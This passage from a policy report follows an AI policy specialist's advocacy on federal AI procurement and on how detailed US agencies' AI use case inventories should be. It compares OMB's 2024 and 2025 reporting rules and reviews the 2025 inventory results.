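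Two parts of M-25-22 resemble Langevin's proposal. GSA had 100 days to plan publicly available guides to buying AI, as GovCIO Media's *White House Releases New Memos on AI Acquisition, Innovation* reported. It also had 200 days to create an online portal where agencies could share what they had learned, according to FedManager's *New White House AI Guidance Focuses on American Products, Reviewing Risk*. There is no evidence that OMB took either idea from her. GSA had already published a guide to buying generative AI, which she cited in her memo, and guides and shared advice are obvious ways to help confused buyers. Neither instruction to GSA included the questionnaire or the map, which were the distinctive parts of her plan.

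A year later, four agencies were not prepared to contribute to the portal, including GSA, which is responsible for it. GAO examined 13 AI acquisitions at GSA and the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs. Officials at all four said they were not prepared because their own policies did not require them to collect lessons from their purchases. GAO recommended that the agencies change their policies, and they agreed.

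The government was also rewriting the rules that Langevin had wanted to map. In April 2025 the president ordered an overhaul of the FAR to keep only provisions that were required by law or otherwise necessary. The council in charge of the regulation began issuing new text part by part, with formal rulemaking to follow. A website based on the old FAR would soon have needed extensive changes, but officials may have needed a guide even more while the rules were only partly rewritten.

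Other orders that spring directed agencies to consolidate their purchasing in GSA and to choose commercial products where they could. Like Langevin's website, this makes buying simpler, but it does so by letting officials order from a contract GSA has already set up instead of working through a whole purchase themselves. In GovCIO Media's *AI Forces Agencies to Rethink Federal Procurement*, a GSA official said the agency also had AI and cybersecurity specialists to help buyers choose a contract, and that standard terms gave agencies consistent expectations about software fixes, access controls and other safeguards. Central contracts give the government more bargaining power, but if GSA leaves out a term on testing or data, every agency that uses the contract goes without it.

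## The 2025 campaign to keep federal AI inventories detailed

In early 2025 Langevin turned from how agencies buy AI to what they tell the public about it. Except for the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies, US federal agencies must publish an annual list of their AI uses, called an AI use case inventory. The Columbia students had wanted the CNJ to compile something similar for Brazil's courts. A use case is one purpose for which an agency develops, buys or uses AI, so the same product can appear many times. In the 2025 lists, 102 entries involved a version of Microsoft's Copilot, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026).

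### Where the inventories came from

President Trump created the inventories in December 2020 with Executive Order 13960. GAO found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of 20 agencies' early inventories, and two agencies had listed software that they later decided was not AI.

Congress then required the inventories by law in the Advancing American AI Act. The Act passed in 2022 as part of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2023, though FAS dates it to 2023. FedScoop's *The US government's annual tally of AI uses is on its way* also gives 2022. Because of the statute, an administration cannot abolish the requirement by replacing a memo. But OMB writes the instructions, so it largely decides how much agencies have to report.

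Shalanda Young, OMB's director under President Biden, required agencies to report more in *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the memo known as M-24-10. Agencies had to identify "rights-impacting" AI, which strongly influences decisions on matters such as housing, credit or jobs, and "safety-impacting" AI, which could endanger people, the environment or critical infrastructure. They also had to report the risks of both kinds and how they were managing those risks.

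The questions were in OMB's *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024). An agency had to say whether it had assessed a risky system's impact, tested it in real conditions and had it independently evaluated. It also had to say how it told people they were dealing with AI, what it had done about differences in performance between demographic groups, and whether people could appeal or choose a human instead.

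### The letter of March 2025

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, and OMB was due to revise M-24-10 by mid-March. On 10 February Langevin (2025) posted a Bluesky thread about the first Trump administration's approach and what it could mean for the inventories. She thought the second administration was "shaping up to be very different", but pointed out that Trump's 2020 order had called for transparent and accountable AI.

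FAS used the same argument on 6 March in *A Call to Uphold OMB Guidance on Federal Agency Use Case Inventories* (2025), a letter to OMB's director, Russell Vought, and to Michael Kratsios at the White House science office. Sixteen other organisations signed it, including Mozilla, Public Citizen and the Electronic Frontier Foundation. They asked the administration to keep the inventories "at their current level of detail" and to give agencies the resources to complete them. Another coalition, led by the civil liberties group ACLU (2025), asked OMB in a letter the same day to keep M-24-10's transparency provisions.

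Appealing to Trump's first term was sensible, given the letter's readers. Vought had signed OMB's 2020 guidance on AI, and Kratsios had said at the time that the first-term policies would "foster public trust", according to FedScoop's *Agency AI use case inventories must stay, groups tell Trump officials*.

The letter names no individual author, but Langevin probably helped draft it, since it shares whole sentences with a post she wrote for the FAS website that day. In the post, *The Federation of American Scientists Calls on OMB* (2025), she argued that detailed inventories build public trust, let people outside government follow the successes and risks of its AI, and show suppliers what agencies need. In the press release (Federation of American Scientists, 2025), she said Americans wanted reassurance that the government's AI was safe and that someone could reduce any harm it did.

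The argument about trust has the least evidence. The letter cites surveys in which few people trust companies or government agencies to use AI safely, but these don't show that publishing inventories would increase trust. Few people are likely to read a spreadsheet of AI uses, and those who do may find things that worry them. The accountability argument is stronger because it doesn't depend on many people reading the inventories. Journalists and researchers have used them to find risky systems and ask about missing safeguards.

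Langevin's main example was the Department of Homeland Security. It had reported 158 active uses of AI, 29 of them high-risk, and had documented how it was reducing the risks of 24 of those 29. She presented this as the level of disclosure worth keeping, but did not say what the department was doing about the other five.

She also wrote that agencies had reported more than 1,700 uses in 2024, "a 200% increase" on the year before. These figures are inconsistent, because Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) gives 710 uses for 2023, which makes the first 2024 count of 1,757 a 147% increase. Martorana (2025), in *AI in Action*, the federal chief information officer's summary of the results, said only that the number had "more than doubled". The final 2024 total of 2,133 would be a 200% increase, but Langevin and the letter paired that percentage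 with the earlier count.

### What OMB kept and cut

OMB replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21 on 3 April 2025. In *Memo 25-21* (2025), it told agencies to keep updating their inventories at least once a year, send them to OMB and publish a version online. The law already required inventories, so this isn't evidence that the letter worked. The letter was about keeping the inventories detailed, and OMB cut much of the detail, as its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) shows.

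| | 2024 instructions | 2025 instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Label for risky uses | Rights-impacting or safety-impacting | High-impact |
| Possible questions about each use | 47 | 32 |
| Questions on risks and safeguards | 13 | 9, only for high-impact uses in full operation |
| Common office uses, such as transcribing meetings | No option to group them | Agencies may group 20 kinds |
| Supplier | Contract number | Supplier's name |
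| Retired uses | Stay on the list | May disappear after one more inventory |
| Uses too sensitive to list, and defence uses | Agencies publish totals | No such requirement |

Some of the cuts did little harm. The 2024 form asked how long staff waited for software tools, which matters to a department's IT managers but hardly to the public. Naming suppliers was an improvement, because few readers would look up a contract number. OMB also added questions about operator training and fail-safes.

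The more serious losses were the questions about notice, differences between demographic groups and the right to choose a human. The answers would have best shown people affected by a system how an agency might treat them. OMB kept the question about appeals and the rule that agencies may not withhold a use just to avoid embarrassment. But unlike in earlier years, it did not publish the 2025 instructions, and FedScoop had to obtain them independently.

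### The 2025 results

Agencies published their lists by late January 2026, after a government shutdown had delayed them, and OMB released the combined inventory in April. It listed 3,611 uses of AI, 445 of them high-impact.

Government Executive reported 105% growth since 2024, comparing the new total with the first 2024 count of 1,757. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* used the final count of 2,133 and put the growth at about 70%. The lower figure is better because the first count was incomplete.

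Even 70% is too high an estimate of how much the government's use of AI grew. NASA's count rose from 18 uses to 425, mainly because it began including research projects it had previously left out. Without NASA, the total grew by about 51%. The total also included some 314 uses that agencies had already retired, along with many pilots and systems still in development.

High-impact uses made up 12% of the 2025 inventory, down from about 16% for rights- or safety-impacting uses in 2024. Part of the fall may come from how agencies applied the new label. AI is high-impact if its output is a "principal basis" for a decision with significant effects, and an agency can argue that a human makes the decision. Brookings matched more than 1,000 entries across the two years and found 32 that had lost their risk label, including nine law enforcement uses at the Department of Justice. Agencies explained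 over half of these changes by saying that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision.

Offices in the same department read the phrase differently. At Homeland Security, Immigration and Customs Enforcement did not classify uses as high-impact if it did not consider them the principal basis for a decision. Customs and Border Protection called similar uses high-impact, though it noted that the output was not the only basis for action. The Department of Health and Human Services labelled only two of its 447 uses high-impact.

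Agencies often left questions about safeguards unanswered. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a count from OMB's data, found the fields blank for 317 or 318 of the 445 high-impact uses, or about 71%. Agencies reported a completed impact assessment for 37 and an established appeal process for 16. These counts partly overstate the gap because they include systems not yet in full operation, for which OMB did not require answers. Brookings used a fairer test, looking only at high-impact systems that agencies had deployed, and still found that over 85% lacked at least some of the required information.

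An agency that left a field blank may still have applied the safeguard. Agencies also had until 3 April 2026 to put the required practices in place, and several added detail around that date. But the contrast with 2024 is large. Martorana reported that by December 2024 agencies had completed impact assessments for over 80% of their rights- or safety-impacting uses. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who had worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that the Department of Veterans Affairs, which accounts for 215 of the 445 high-impact uses, had explained its safeguards in more detail in 2024. She said the department might still be taking the same care, but the missing detail made her less confident of it.

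### The cost of reporting

The administration thought agencies were adopting AI too slowly. Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, largely blamed "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes" in the announcement of the new memos (White House, 2025). A long form takes up the time of the few employees who understand AI, and some of the information it collects has little value. Brookings found that some agencies had listed ordinary statistical programming languages as AI uses, sometimes more than once. OMB also had a point when it called it impracticable to list every use of AI in commercial software separately, now that word processors and phones include AI.

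This is a good argument for grouping routine uses, which the letter was too broad to allow when it asked OMB to keep everything, but a weak one for asking less about risky systems. The questions about risky systems apply to roughly one use in eight, and M-25-21 requires agencies to test and assess these systems anyway, so most of the extra work is in publishing the answers. The rules that Brookings says slow adoption mainly cover security approval, purchasing and collecting information from the public. They don't include the inventories, which Brookings wants OMB to improve.

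Some other countries require more than the United States does. Schneier on Security's *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning* (2026) points to France, where a 2016 law requires agencies to notify people of automated administrative decisions and let them appeal to a human. Canada, which launched a register similar to the American one in 2025, also requires the scored impact assessments that Langevin had described to Brazil's Senate commission.

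### Langevin's latest known work

Langevin returned to M-25-21 in *Who Governs Government AI?* (11 March 2026), an article for FAS and her most recent known publication. By then she was more concerned with whether agencies had the staff to follow the rules than with the form. M-25-21 leaves much of the procedure to each agency, and she expected well-funded agencies to cope while smaller ones fell behind, including some whose systems affect poor people most.

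She compared four agencies' plans for complying with the memo. Homeland Security and GSA had review processes. The Department of Labor had an impact assessment form, but its completed assessments did not appear to be public. The Court Services and Offender Supervision Agency, a small body in the justice system, was still working out its procedures. Langevin accepted that agencies face different risks and should assess them in their own way, but she wanted a common minimum procedure. She noted that 317,000 federal workers had left in 2025 and that the government had cut some of its specialist technology teams, so it was hard to tell how much AI expertise remained.

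One of Langevin's criticisms of M-25-21 is mistaken. Both memos let an agency's chief AI officer waive a safeguard, and she wrote that the new one was more permissive because it allowed waivers where a rule would "create an unacceptable impediment". OMB had used the same words in its 2024 instructions. Her point about pilot projects is better supported, since M-25-21 exempts them from the minimum safeguards if they are small, short and approved by the chief AI officer.

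The inventory OMB released a month later supports her worry about inconsistency but suggests that staffing only partly explains it. Immigration and Customs Enforcement and Customs and Border Protection applied the high-impact label differently, even though both belong to the department she described as one of the better prepared. Even with more staff, agencies would need OMB to settle what "principal basis" means.

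Tech Policy Press, an online publication on technology and democracy, has a contributor page with a short biography of Langevin, but no known article by her. FAS still listed her as an AI policy specialist on 23 June 2026. That month it described her former colleague Oliver Stephenson, who had also spoken for the March 2025 letter, as a "former" associate director, so it was updating at least some of its staff pages. There is no public record of a later change in her position.
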